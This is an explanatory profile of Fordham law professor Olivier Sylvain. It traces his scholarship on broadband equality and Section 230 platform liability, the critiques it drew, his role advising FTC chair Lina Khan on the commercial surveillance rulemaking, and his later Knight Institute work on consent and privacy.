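# Olivier Sylvain: legal scholar of platform regulation and former adviser at the Federal Trade Commission

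## What did Olivier Sylvain do before he went into government?

Olivier Sylvain is a law professor at Fordham University in New York. He studies communications law, the liability of online platforms and the commercial use of personal data, and his law review articles cover the regulation of platforms and artificial intelligence (AI). From 2021 to 2023 he advised Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices much of the platform and AI industry. He later became a fellow at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which works on free speech and new technology. His book *Reclaiming the Internet* came out in March 2026. His contributor profile at Just Security lists testimony to Congress among his recent work on platforms, AI and commercial surveillance (the collection, analysis and sale of data about people by companies for profit).

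Much of that work concerns Section 230, a US statute of 1996 (47 U.S.C. § 230). Its central sentence bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory review, the victim can sue the user but generally not the site, whereas a newspaper can be sued over a defamatory letter it prints. A second provision protects services that, in good faith, take down material they consider objectionable. These protections do not apply to federal criminal law, intellectual property claims, or content that the service helped to create. Intermediary liability is the legal responsibility of a company that carries or hosts other people's content for harm connected with that content. Many disputes over it concern whether the service helped to create the content, and the same question arises with chatbots because they compose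 their own answers.

The FTC enforces US consumer protection and competition law. Its main consumer protection power is a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so federal cases about personal data often rely on these two tests.

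### Training, practice and Fordham

Sylvain earned a BA from Williams College, a law degree from Georgetown University Law Center and a PhD from Columbia University, according to his biography published by PLI, which runs continuing education for lawyers. Before he taught, he held a Karpatkin Fellowship in the national legal office of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in New York and was a litigation associate at the law firm Jenner & Block in Washington, according to Fordham Law School's announcement of his FTC post.

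He was an associate professor at Fordham from at least 2016 to late 2017, and a full professor by July 2018. He taught administrative law, legislation and regulation, information law and data protection. He also directed the university's McGannon Center for Communications Research and later became academic director of its Center for Law and Information Policy as well. An earlier profile, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's *Olivier Sylvain, J.D., Ph.D*, describes him as running the first centre and about to take over the second. In 2020 the Knight Foundation gave him a grant for work on platform liability, the social effects of AI and community-owned computing.

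Outside the university, Sylvain served on the executive committee of the board of the ACLU's New York affiliate, and then as the board's president until September 2021. He also advised the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which fights online abuse such as posting intimate images without consent.

### Cities as internet providers

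Before platform liability became his main subject, Sylvain published an article in 2010 on how the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, made its broadband policy. He later explained in a footnote to *Network Equality* (2016) that he had criticized the agency for relying too uncritically on the norms of engineers and neglecting procedures that give the public a say.

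*Broadband Localism*, published in the *Ohio State Law Journal* in 2012, examined the public's say in local government decisions about broadband. Local governments had begun to supply broadband where large providers had left gaps in service, often together with private firms and what planners call anchor institutions. Nineteen states forbade or restricted such networks, and three more were considering doing so. Defenders of those laws feared that a public competitor would distort the market. They also relied on an old legal doctrine that a city is a "mere creature" of its state and has only the powers the state allows.

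Sylvain thought the doctrine a poor fit here because Congress had already given municipalities a distinct role in several fields of federal law, including telecommunications and cable television, from which broadband descends. He also argued that a local network is accountable to local voters and reflects local priorities in a way that a blanket state ban does not. He concluded that Congress should preempt the state restrictions, meaning override them by federal law, or else that courts should accept cities as a basic part of how public law works in this field. His argument reflected a view of the internet as a physical thing that people decide to build in one place and not in another. *Internet Federalism*, by Narechania and Stallman, cites the article for that point and quotes his remark that the fashionable metaphors of clouds and space are "more romance than reality".

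The accountability argument is stronger against the outright bans on municipal networks that a few states passed than against laws requiring public hearings, a published business plan or approval by local voters. A compulsory local vote may slow a project down, but it is hard to argue that it undermines local democracy.

Cities also had little success challenging state restrictions under existing federal law. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state laws that keep "any entity" out of telecommunications did not protect a state's own cities. In 2014 Chattanooga's municipal power company and the city of Wilson, North Carolina, asked the FCC to set aside their states' restrictions. The agency agreed, relying on a different provision, but a federal appeals court reversed its decision. That left Congress, where Sylvain had originally looked for a solution.

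### Equality before innovation

*Network Equality* is the fullest statement of his early position. In February 2015, the FCC had adopted strong rules on network neutrality, which bars internet providers from blocking particular websites and applications or discriminating between them. Sylvain supported the rules but disputed the reasoning behind them. The argument was that an open network lets developers invent new applications, the applications attract users, and the users' demand persuades providers to invest in better infrastructure, which eventually reaches people who have bad service or none. He called this "the trickle down theory of Internet innovation".

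His first objection is based on the text of the Communications Act, which created the FCC. The act's opening paragraph gives the agency the task of making service available, so far as possible, to everyone in the country, and in 1996 Congress added the words "without discrimination on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, or sex". Another provision calls for services and rates that are "reasonably comparable" across the country. By Sylvain's count, "innovation" occurs twice in the act and "innovative" once, in passages about telephone rates and public broadcasting. He ranks innovation as a third-order priority at best. He adds that the neutrality rules would stay in force even after every household had a good connection, so universal service can hardly be their purpose.

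A word count is weak evidence of what a legislature wanted, and Sylvain grants that a federal court had accepted investment in infrastructure as a legitimate aim of such rules. The comparability clause also uses urban areas as the standard, so it is useful to a farmer without a cable line but less so to a poor household in the Bronx, whose case has to rest on the opening paragraph.

The second objection is empirical. Drawing on surveys by the FCC, the Census Bureau and the Pew Research Center, Sylvain separates three things that the phrase "digital divide" tends to blur:

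- **Availability.** In 2012 the FCC counted 19 million Americans, 6 percent of the population, with no fixed broadband on offer where they lived. Three-quarters of them were in rural areas.
- **Adoption.** As of 2013, about 76 percent of non-Hispanic White households had broadband at home, against 65 percent of Hispanic and 60 percent of non-Hispanic Black households.
- **Use.** Among smartphone owners, 38 percent of Black and Latino users relied on the phone to go online, against 17 percent of White users.

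The last gap matters because a phone is a poor substitute for a computer. In a 2016 interview, Fordham Law News' *Olivier Sylvain Fights for Equitable Tech Access*, Sylvain said that people can't write an essay properly on a phone, or program on one at all. He also worried that relying more heavily on phones exposes minorities to more police surveillance.

From these figures he argues that openness alone could widen the gaps. The first people to gain from a neutral network are those who already have fast connections and the skills to exploit them, and their lead compounds. His example is high-frequency trading, where firms profit from being milliseconds ahead and an ordinary connection is a handicap. The data show that the gaps exist but not that neutrality made them worse, and Sylvain says only that it could.

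One figure in Sylvain's own evidence counts against his argument. Nearly half of the households that could have had broadband but did not subscribe said they did not want it, while only about a quarter blamed the monthly price. Sylvain attributes this lack of interest partly to unfamiliarity, since about a fifth of non-adopters said they did not know enough about the online world. If he is right, getting more households online requires teaching people about the internet as well as building networks and lowering prices.

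The article's broadest argument, which reaches beyond broadband, is about why equality matters at all. The legal scholar Jerry Kang had noticed some years earlier that people argued for network neutrality by its consequences, such as growth and investment, but argued for civil rights as a matter of principle. Sylvain wanted arguments from principle in communications policy too. He reasoned that being connected is part of belonging to a society, so people without a connection have a claim to one whether or not they will ever invent anything. In his view, the claim is strongest for racial minorities, the poor and others who face disadvantages elsewhere in life, because they have the most to gain from a way around those disadvantages.

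In practice this meant going further with policies that Congress and the FCC had already begun. Congress had put a little over $7 billion into broadband grants and loans in 2009, and it subsidised connections for schools. The FCC had raised the minimum speed that counts as broadband to 25 megabits per second for downloads, brought mobile service under the same rules as fixed lines, and tried to free municipal networks from state restrictions. But the appeals court overturned the decision on municipal networks within months of the article's publication, and the FCC repealed the neutrality rules in 2017. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal in which law professors recommend recent work they admire, called the article a "refreshing reminder" that internet policy involves more than maximising innovation.

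### The West Harlem network

Sylvain then had a chance to test the idea. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, awarded $1 million over three years for a community-run computing network in Harlem. Dan Kilper, an engineer at the University of Arizona, led the project. The Federalist Society's speaker biography, *Olivier Sylvain*, describes Sylvain as a principal investigator and places the prototype in West Harlem.

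At the local library, people had to book a computer and got 45 minutes. Broadband cost residents an average of $55 a month and one in four Manhattan households went without, according to the University of Arizona's *In Harlem, a Digital Renaissance Takes Shape* (2017). The engineers wanted to cut the cost of the computer as well as the connection. They planned to do the processing on servers in the neighbourhood itself, known as an edge cloud, so a resident would need only a keyboard, a mouse and a screen. The team meant to build about 100 of these terminals for free public use. Specialists would keep the servers secure, so users would not have to patch their own machines.

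Such a design gives a good deal of power to whoever runs the servers, and Sylvain worked on that problem with Sheila Foster, a former Fordham colleague who had moved to Georgetown and who studies how city residents can govern shared resources. They set out to write a binding legal agreement that would place the network in a trust, governed jointly by users, the wider neighbourhood, public bodies and private partners. In the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Bridging Harlem's Digital Divide*, Foster compared it to a community land trust, in which a non-profit body keeps ownership of the ground so that the homes on it stay affordable. Here the shared asset would be computing and bandwidth. "Broadband deployment and adoption are eminently local problems", Sylvain told Fordham University when it reported the grant, restating the thesis of his 2012 article.

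The team was still presenting the work at an NSF meeting in 2021, and Sylvain was among the contributors to Kilper, Carter and colleagues' *A Novel Architecture for Secure Energy Efficient Community-Edge-Clouds with Application in Harlem* (2021). The project has since ended. In LabGov's *Harlem E-Project*, Foster's research group credits it with a working edge cloud, models for shared governance, a legal analysis of the regulatory barriers to community ownership, and sessions in which residents ranked what they wanted from the devices. This summary comes from a project partner, and it doesn't include the number of households connected or mention a signed trust. Based on that summary, Harlem is better evidence that the technology and legal design are feasible than that a neighbourhood can run such a network for years.

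By then Sylvain was applying the same standard to the companies that use communications networks. His *Integrative Information Platforms*, published in July 2018, deals with zero-rating, in which a mobile provider doesn't count data used by certain applications against customers' monthly limits. Supporters said it brought poor people online, while opponents said it broke network neutrality or let governments avoid building affordable service for everyone. Sylvain proposed to judge it, like any communications technology, by how far it enables all members of a community to take part in public life on equal terms.

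## What did he argue about Section 230 before 2021?

Sylvain's standard of equal participation was hard to enforce against companies that host other people's posts, because Section 230 kept most claims against them out of court. He addressed the statute in *Intermediary Design Duties* (2018), a law review article; *Discriminatory Designs on User Data* (2018), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute; and *Platform Realism, Informational Inequality, and Section 230 Reform*, which appeared in November 2021, the year he went to the FTC. In all three, he argued that judges had expanded the statute's limited protection until it was nearly unlimited, and that women, racial minorities and other frequent targets of abuse suffered most of the resulting harm.

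### How *Zeran* widened the statute

Before 1996, online services took a legal risk by moderating their forums. One court had ruled that CompuServe, which had no content rules, was not liable for a user's defamatory post. Another held Prodigy liable for such a post because it enforced content rules. Congress wrote Section 230 to remove that risk.

*Zeran v. America Online* settled what the new law meant. In 1995 an unknown user of America Online (AOL) posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts. He received many abusive calls, complained to AOL, and later sued the company for taking too long to remove the posts.

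Under traditional defamation law, a distributor such as a bookshop, unlike a newspaper, is responsible only once it knows or should know that the material is defamatory. Section 230 forbids treating a service as a "publisher or speaker" but does not mention distributors. Zeran therefore argued that AOL became liable once he had warned it. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so the statute protected AOL.

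After that ruling, a service could know that a post was unlawful, leave it up and still be immune. The judges reasoned that if companies were liable for each of a "staggering" number of messages, they would allow far fewer. They also expected companies to police their sites even without that liability, to keep their customers happy. Courts across the country adopted both arguments.

Sylvain's complaint is partly about the text. The heading of the operative provision refers to the "Good Samaritan", the man in the biblical parable who stops to help an injured stranger. If a service that does nothing is already immune, he argues, the law gives it no reason to help anyone. Under the broad reading, the clause on good-faith takedowns still has one use, protecting a company from users angry that it removed their posts, but this is much narrower than the heading suggests.

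He also points to the statute's exception for content that the service helped to create or develop. Courts came to ask whether the service had "materially contributed" to what made the content illegal, which is much harder to show. They usually decided this before discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the plaintiff can demand internal documents, so plaintiffs had to explain how a company's software contributed to the harm without having seen how the software worked.

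Sylvain accepts that judges had good reason to read Section 230's central sentence broadly, and that users have gained many services. He doubts that entrepreneurs needed the immunity to build those services, because people in the mid-1990s already expected the internet to create lucrative markets. This can't be tested, but his own account of how eagerly investors backed sites for user-generated content after 1996 suggests that the protection mattered to them.

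### From carrying posts to shaping them

The broad reading of Section 230 made most sense for a company that passed messages along without much interest in them. *Intermediary Design Duties* starts from the claim that few large companies still worked that way by 2018. Most collected data on what users said and did, used it to decide what each person saw, and made money from it in other markets, chiefly advertising. For example, people join a social network to keep up with friends, and the network sells advertisers access to them, sorted by interests and habits.

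Sylvain argued that this second business falls outside what Congress meant to protect. He proposed that courts shield a company only so far as it is a true passive conduit or takes good-faith steps to remove illegal content. A company would lose immunity where it processed and published user data in a secondary market in ways from which its users did not knowingly or directly benefit. He thought the rule would probably not protect Facebook or Airbnb.

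The proposal is broad, since nearly every free website relies on advertising. It also depends on what a company does with data, which may be unrelated to the harm in a given case. A defamatory restaurant review injures the owner in the same way whether or not the site sells targeted advertisements next to it.

*Discriminatory Designs on User Data* ties the injury more closely to the business. Its premise is that the design of a service affects how its users treat one another. Twitter allowed pseudonyms, which encouraged both playful invention and harassment. Airbnb required guests to give their real names and encouraged them to add a photograph, so that hosts would trust them. In a Harvard Business School experiment that Sylvain cites in both 2018 works, hosts accepted about 50 percent of guests with distinctively White names and 42 percent of otherwise identical guests with distinctively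 African-American names. Airbnb also offered "instant bookings" without the elaborate profile, but Sylvain thought this left guests to choose between a friendly welcome and fair treatment.

He asked courts to examine how a particular design enabled a particular harm, and to let plaintiffs sue companies that "knowingly or negligently" helped spread harmful content. He ruled out anything like strict liability, which applies however careful a company has been, and wanted to keep a safe harbour for companies that try in good faith to block illegal material. He thought judges could take this approach under the existing text, although Congress could help by adding an exception for civil-rights violations.

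### A landlord uses Facebook's advertising tool

Sylvain's main example was housing. In October 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. A landlord who didn't want Black tenants could write an innocent advertisement that gave the number of bedrooms, the rent and a phone number, then use Facebook's tool to exclude a demographic category for people with an African-American "affinity".

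The landlord does nothing further. Facebook's software has already worked out who belongs in the category from what people liked and did on the site, and it withholds the advertisement from them while showing it to others. Those left out have no way of knowing the flat was on offer, so they are unlikely ever to complain.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing advertisements that indicate a racial preference, and Section 230 doesn't protect the landlord on any reading. The dispute is over whether it protects Facebook. On the broad reading it does, because the advertisement is somebody else's information and Facebook merely supplied what it called a "neutral tool". A judge would dismiss the case against Facebook at the outset, and civil-rights groups would have to find and sue thousands of landlords one by one. On Sylvain's reading, Facebook can be sued for its own part, because it devised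 the category, put people into it and carried out the exclusion. The wording of the advertisement is lawful, and the discrimination lies in the choice of audience, which the landlord makes with tools Facebook built.

Two appeals court decisions from 2008 show how close the question was. The Seventh Circuit held that Craigslist, the classified advertising site, was immune for housing notices in which users stated racial and other preferences, because Craigslist had neither written the notices nor induced anyone to write them. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit ruled differently on two parts of the same website. Roommates.com made subscribers state preferences about gender, sexual orientation and family status from a drop-down menu, and the court denied it immunity for that menu. The site also gave subscribers an empty box for comments, in which some wrote that they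 wanted only White housemates. The court held that the site was immune for those comments, even though it had encouraged people to fill in the box.

Facebook wrote the categories in its advertising tool, as Roommates.com wrote its menu, but it didn't require advertisers to use them. Sylvain thought the *Roommates.com* court used the right method but didn't take it far enough. He called the menu "clumsy" compared with a system that infers people's characteristics from their behaviour and sells access to them.

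A site that loses immunity can still win its case. Roommates.com did so in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit decided that the Fair Housing Act does not apply to people choosing someone to share their home. What mattered more to Sylvain was that the same decision confirmed that the Fair Housing Council could sue. The site had not discriminated against the Council, but investigating it had used up the Council's resources. When victims can't tell that they have been excluded, an organisation may be the only party able to bring a claim.

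### Why he puts unequal harm at the centre

Sylvain gave discrimination priority over other legal problems for reasons separate from his arguments about data and design. In *Network Equality*, he had found an aim of equal service in the Communications Act, and he thought an immunity for communications companies should respect that aim.

He also thought the victims were predictable. His leading example besides housing was nonconsensual pornography, the distribution of nude images of people who never agreed to it. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, a woman's former boyfriend made a fake dating profile with nude pictures and her work number, and men came to her workplace looking for her. Sylvain distinguished nonconsensual pornography from defamation, which mainly injures one person's reputation. Networks of sites pass such images around to humiliate young women, which in his view discourages women in general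 from taking part in public life online. Boycotting a bad service is a poor remedy because it leaves people who were already excluded with even less access.

This gives him an answer to the usual free speech argument. Defenders of broad immunity worry that companies afraid of liability would delete lawful posts. Sylvain wants them to also count the posts that harassed people never write. He does not try to measure either quantity, but some evidence supports him. *Section 230's Challenge to Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (Citron, 2018) cites a Pew survey in which people who had suffered severe harassment were more likely to report changing their username or deleting their profile.

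### The replies to the 2018 essay

The Knight Institute published responses from three scholars within a week of the essay: Danielle Citron, a law professor who had written about online abuse for a decade; James Grimmelmann of Cornell Tech; and Daphne Keller of Stanford, a former associate general counsel at Google.

Grimmelmann's *To Err Is Platform* (2018) explains why liability might lead companies to remove lawful speech. A company that risks paying damages for bad posts, and earns almost nothing from any single good one, will delete whatever looks doubtful. Lawyers call this collateral censorship. Grimmelmann accepts that immunity leaves some illegal material online, and he weighs that mistake against the mistake of removing lawful speech. He thinks liability makes sense where a company can reliably tell legal from illegal material, or where the illegal material is so plentiful and harmful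 that removing it justifies losing some lawful speech.

In Grimmelmann's view, Section 230 was never about whether a host was passive. Even the most passive host helps cause the harm, since the post would not have appeared without it, and a very active host may still not know the fact that matters. A pornography site can sort its videos in great detail without learning whether the person in one of them consented. Grimmelmann allowed that Facebook's advertising tool might be different, because a category labelled "African American (US)" was so transparent.

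Sylvain had argued that companies which use software to rank and target billions of posts can't claim that there are too many to police. Keller (2018), in *Toward a Clearer Conversation About Platform Liability*, doubted that such software recognises legal violations, and cited a 2017 report that put the accuracy of commercial language filters at 70 to 80 percent. Filters have become much better since then, but even a perfect one couldn't determine from the posts alone whether a damaging accusation was true.

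Sylvain took up automation again in *Recovering Tech's Humanity* (2019), a reply to the legal scholar Tim Wu. Wu had suggested that automated systems were displacing human judgment in content moderation because court-like procedures were too slow for the volume of posts, and that this was for the best. Sylvain replied that Section 230 had kept the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, from shaping moderation at all. If so, the courts' absence from moderation is weak evidence that they could not have handled it.

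Keller's evidence on over-removal came from copyright, where companies already have to act on complaints. False accusations are common, and companies often comply with them. Ecuador's government, for example, had used bogus copyright claims to suppress videos of police brutality. Keller added that wrongful removals appear to harm vulnerable groups most. This is a difficulty for Sylvain, because the people he wants to protect could be harmed when platforms remove too much as well as when they remove too little.

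Keller also questioned whether Section 230 was to blame for his examples. Much hateful speech is lawful under the First Amendment, so companies would not be liable for it even without immunity. Facebook said it already banned discriminatory housing advertisements, and it was unclear whether offering a tool with many legal uses broke the Fair Housing Act. If Airbnb's use of photographs did break the Act, Airbnb would probably already lack immunity under *Roommates.com*. Her point about lawful speech is sound. Her point about Facebook's ban looks weaker now, because Facebook could enforce the ban as loosely as it liked and the discrimination continued.

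Citron agreed with Sylvain about the harm but thought he had asked for too little. She thought Section 230 doesn't cover claims that the harm came from how a company built its service, and not merely from what a user posted. In case judges disagreed, she wanted Congress to protect only services that take "reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses", a proposal she made with Benjamin Wittes. She wanted Congress to avoid a separate exception for each kind of harm because such a list would always be out of date. What counts as reasonable would vary with the service. A network with millions of posts a day could not plausibly answer complaints of abuse within a day or two, but it might be able to use software that detects material already found unlawful. She answered the warning that liability would ruin the internet by saying that employers had once said much the same about sexual harassment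 law.

Her test is easier to state than Sylvain's, but it would leave companies unsure what a court will find reasonable, and unsure companies tend to delete posts. His essay was open to the same objection. Pozen (2018), in *Intermediary Immunity and Discriminatory Designs*, the introduction to the exchange, noted that Sylvain "does not go into detail" on the standard of liability. Sylvain rejected strict liability and proposed a safe harbour for good-faith efforts, which partly addresses the concern about lawful speech. But the word "negligently" weakens that protection, because a company can be negligent about posts it has never noticed.

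The worry is much weaker for housing advertisements. Facebook could disable racial targeting for them without judging anybody's opinions, and hardly any lawful speech would disappear. Harassment and nonconsensual images are harder to handle because the company has to decide about each post, often without knowing the facts.

### From judges to Congress

By 2021 Sylvain had decided that courts could not fix Section 230 alone. He wrote in *Platform Realism* that Congress was probably the best place to fix it, given the statute's plain language. The essay's premise is that hosting speech is incidental to the real business of social media, which is to hold people's attention and collect their data for advertisers. That undercuts the second argument in *Zeran*, because a company paid for attention will moderate when users or advertisers start to leave but otherwise has little reason to.

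He saw courts becoming more careful. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit dismissed a case against the Experience Project, a site that matched people by interest. Wesley Greer, a user looking for heroin, had received a notification from the site's software and died after buying heroin from another member that contained fentanyl. The court held that notifications merely helped users to communicate. In 2021 the same court let parents sue over Snapchat's "Speed Filter", which displayed a user's speed on a photo. Their sons had died in a crash at up to 113 miles per hour, and users believed that the app rewarded going over 100.

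The parents' complaint in *Lemmon v. Snap* differed because it concerned a feature that gave teenagers a reason to speed, not what anyone had posted. Sylvain expected the ruling to inspire new lawsuits. In March 2026, juries in two states found Meta and Google liable for harm to young users, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *Olivier Sylvain Wants to Reclaim the Internet from Big Tech*. A theory of liability based on design is harder to apply to Greer's case, because the danger came from what another user was selling.

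He asked Congress to withdraw immunity where a service's design produces results that conflict with established consumer-protection and civil-rights law, especially where the company knows of the harm and can stop it. He did not insist that services monitor everything, and he praised a Senate bill that would have required them to remove material within four days of being told that a court had found it unlawful. He also accepted that most political falsehoods and amateur medical advice are legal, and that his reform would not require anyone to remove them. These limits address much of what Keller and Grimmelmann had said.

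Sylvain went further on advertising than he had in 2018, proposing to judge ads by who saw them instead of by the categories advertisers could select. In March 2019, Facebook had settled five civil-rights cases, including one in which Sylvain was a consultant, and agreed to stop the use of protected categories in ads for housing, jobs and credit. Two years later, journalists and researchers were still finding that its ads reached people unequally by age and sex. Software can combine harmless details, such as tastes in food, into a good substitute for a removed category, so an employer's ad may reach mostly men even if the employer excludes nobody.

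An outcome test catches this, but it is expensive. Sylvain wanted companies to lose the Section 230 defence at least until discovery had shown how they deliver advertisements, so an innocent company would pay for months of litigation before it could win. Grimmelmann had warned that such costs also push companies to delete too much, and Sylvain observed that large firms cope with regulation more easily than small ones. He replied that lawmakers accepted such burdens when they passed the civil-rights laws. That argument is persuasive for housing and jobs, where Congress decided that discriminatory advertising was worth suppressing. It is less persuasive for the abuse and harassment discussed in his 2018 essay, much of which no statute forbids.

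## What did he work on at the FTC and the Knight Institute?

On July 28, 2020, before he entered government, Sylvain made his case on Section 230 to a Senate subcommittee in testimony about the PACT Act, a bill he later praised in *Platform Realism*. At the time, the bill would have given large services 24 hours, rather than the later four days, to remove posts that a court had ruled illegal. It would also have stopped companies from using Section 230 as a defense against civil suits by federal agencies such as the FTC.

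Many Republicans were then accusing social media companies of suppressing conservative posts. In his written statement, *Testimony of Professor Olivier Sylvain* (2020), he told the senators that he thought the companies' moderation decisions were neither unlawful nor imprudent. He wanted the senators to look at the advertising business instead, and said that the immunity had let companies develop "a cool, above-it-all indifference" to the law and to the people they hurt.

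He asked Congress to narrow the immunity but did not suggest wording, and he repeated his call for judges to examine design. He saw signs that judges were already doing so, but one of his examples, *Oberdorf v. Amazon*, was weak. In that case, a woman lost the sight in one eye when a dog collar from an outside seller on Amazon broke. In July 2019, an appeals court panel let her sue Amazon, but the full court set that ruling aside a month later to hear the case again.

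### Senior adviser to Lina Khan

Khan appointed Sylvain on October 7, 2021, according to the law firm Hunton's privacy blog. He took leave from Fordham to advise her on issues including rulemaking and emerging technology.

That November the FTC gave his title as Senior Advisor on Technology and placed him in an informal AI Strategy Group with Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. All three came from the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI and is critical of the large technology companies. The group was to work with the agency's chief technology officer and advise staff across the FTC on new technology, but it could not open cases or make rules. This was a year before ChatGPT was released, and regulators were mostly concerned with AI software that ranks, scores or identifies people. Kak, for instance, had worked on the regulation of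 biometric systems such as face recognition.

### The commercial surveillance notice

On August 11, 2022, the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to begin the FTC's most ambitious rulemaking on technology in those years. Until then, the agency had policed privacy mostly one company at a time. It generally could not fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court had taken away the agency's main tool for recovering money for consumers. A rule would let the FTC declare particular practices unlawful in advance and seek penalties for a company's first violation.

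The commissioners started with an advance notice, in which they proposed no rule but asked the public 95 questions on subjects including children, data security, automated decisions and the costs of regulation. Several related to Sylvain's scholarship. The FTC asked whether consent still meant much, given the scale and opacity of data collection, how to measure discrimination by algorithms, and whether Section 230 would prevent it from regulating targeted advertising. It also asked about data minimisation, a rule that a company may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. Sylvain recommends such a rule in his 2026 book.

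Congress deliberately made this kind of rulemaking slow, and it usually takes years. After reading the comments, the FTC has to publish the text of a proposed rule with an analysis of its costs and benefits, and it needs reason to believe that the practices are widespread. It must then offer a hearing, where interested parties can sometimes cross-examine witnesses about disputed facts. The FTC can adopt a final rule only after these steps, and companies can challenge that rule in court.

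The two Republican commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, dissented. Phillips objected that the FTC was acting as a legislature, because the notice covered so much of the economy and gave so little idea of what the agency intended. Wilson worried mainly that the notice would give members of Congress an excuse to drop a bipartisan privacy bill, which a House committee had just approved by 53 votes to 2. Khan replied that the agency would reconsider if Congress acted.

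Phillips had the better objection. A company reading the 95 questions could not tell which of its practices were at risk, although the FTC would have had to specify them in a later proposal. Wilson's fear is hard to support in hindsight. The bill died, but the best-known obstacle was California leaders' complaint that it would override their state's stronger law.

The FTC received more than 11,000 comments but had still not proposed a rule when Khan left in January 2025. The notice therefore created no binding requirements, and it was again up to Congress and the states to address consent and data minimisation.

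The published notice lists Sylvain among the staff members to contact about it, and he moderated a panel at the public forum that the FTC held in September 2022. He was therefore one of the people who worked on the notice, but the commissioners decided what went into it, and no evidence links him to any particular question in it.

His connection to the agency's enforcement is much weaker. While he was there, the FTC sued the data broker Kochava for selling phone locations that could be used to follow people to clinics and places of worship. It also brought cases against GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, and BetterHelp, which sells online therapy, for sharing health information with advertisers. Those cases fit his views, but enforcement lawyers prepared them and the commissioners approved them, so they are evidence of the FTC's priorities under Khan but little evidence of his own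 work.

### The Knight fellowship

After Sylvain left the FTC in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute appointed him to a two-year term as a senior policy research fellow. He was to lead projects on privacy and on digital public infrastructure, meaning online services built to serve the public rather than to earn advertising revenue. The institute was best known for lawsuits and research, and he said it had asked him to help "build a policy-facing aspect to this work".

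As part of that job, he worked with Nadine Farid Johnson, the institute's policy director, to help oversee a Policy Lab run with Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs. Students would take a seminar on the law of online public debate and then join faculty members and the institute's litigators on a practical project, such as conducting an empirical study or drafting a bill.

On May 16, 2025, Sylvain and the Knight Institute held a meeting called "Surveillance Ascendant, Democracy in Free Fall" at the National Press Club in Washington. It was about free speech and consumer protection in an era of commercial surveillance (Fordham Law News, *Prof. Olivier Sylvain Talks About Threats to Speech and Privacy*, 2025). These subjects are connected because a government that wants to know what people read and say can often buy or demand records that companies already hold.

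Sylvain was still a Knight fellow on March 20, 2026, although a two-year term that began in 2023 would have ended in 2025. That day, he moderated a panel on privacy as a human right at the Fordham International Law Journal's *Emergent Global Trends in Data Governance* (2026). The institute still called him a fellow on April 6. His status in late 2026 is less certain.

### Why he distrusts consent

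Under the notice and consent approach to privacy, a company may use people's personal data once it has told them and they have agreed. When Sylvain joined the institute, he was writing an essay that, according to the institute, raised "substantial doubts" about whether consent works under commercial surveillance. He was responding to two binding decisions of the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between Europe's national privacy regulators. These were almost certainly its December 2022 decisions on Facebook and Instagram.

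Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as the user's consent or the need to carry out a contract with the user. When the law took effect in 2018, Facebook's owner, now called Meta, relied on its contract with users. On this theory, anyone who accepted the terms of service had agreed to a product that included personalised advertising. Guggenberger (2024), in *Consent as Friction*, calls the practice "surveillance by adhesion", after the legal term for a contract that the customer must either accept as written or refuse.

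The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta, was prepared to accept the theory, but the board overruled it, finding that personalised advertising was not necessary to perform the contract (Human Rights Research, *Consent and Data in Social Media*). Ireland announced fines of €390 million at the start of 2023. *The Battle for the Soul of the GDPR* (Francis, 2023) treats the fines as a sign of the limits of a law based on procedure.

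Meta next argued that it had a "legitimate interest" in tracking people for advertising. The EU's highest court rejected that in July 2023, and a few months later the Irish regulator, on the board's instructions, barred Meta from using either argument, leaving consent as the only option. Meta then let its European users either agree to the tracking or pay €9.99 a month for a service without ads, as IAPP's *Pay, OK or a third way* describes.

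After five years of litigation under one of the world's strictest privacy laws, users who had once clicked "accept" were given a second option, which they had to pay for. This is the sort of result we would expect if Sylvain's doubts are right. His underlying complaint is that the company knows what it collects, what it can infer and who will pay for the result, while the person clicking knows almost none of this. Longer notices do not help much. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, two privacy researchers, estimated in 2008 that an American who read the privacy policy of every website they visited would spend more than 200 hours a year doing it.

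Guggenberger gives a reason to keep consent anyway. If regulators insist on a real choice, with separate permission for each use of the data, consent becomes so hard to get and so easy to challenge in court that personalised advertising may no longer be worthwhile. This argument has some support, as the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the pay-or-consent offer in April 2025, under a separate law on competition in digital markets.

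But Guggenberger defends consent because it obstructs surveillance, not because it gives people control over their data. It obstructs surveillance only when a regulator is willing to fight for years. A direct limit on what companies may collect, which Sylvain prefers, is a simpler way to reduce surveillance. However, it could prevent some people from knowingly trading their data for a free service.

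### Can users fix their own feeds?

Sylvain makes a similar argument against middleware, third-party software that lets users change what a platform shows them or how it treats them. An ad blocker is an early example. In *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware*, Singh (2025) supports a version in which a marketplace of competing algorithms would replace each platform's own system for choosing and ranking posts. Someone could stay on Facebook with all their friends and let a newspaper or a charity decide which posts appear first.

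The software usually connects through an application programming interface (API), which a platform provides so that other programs can read data and carry out actions. If the platform refuses access, a developer can sometimes write a program that reads the web pages directly, as a browser does.

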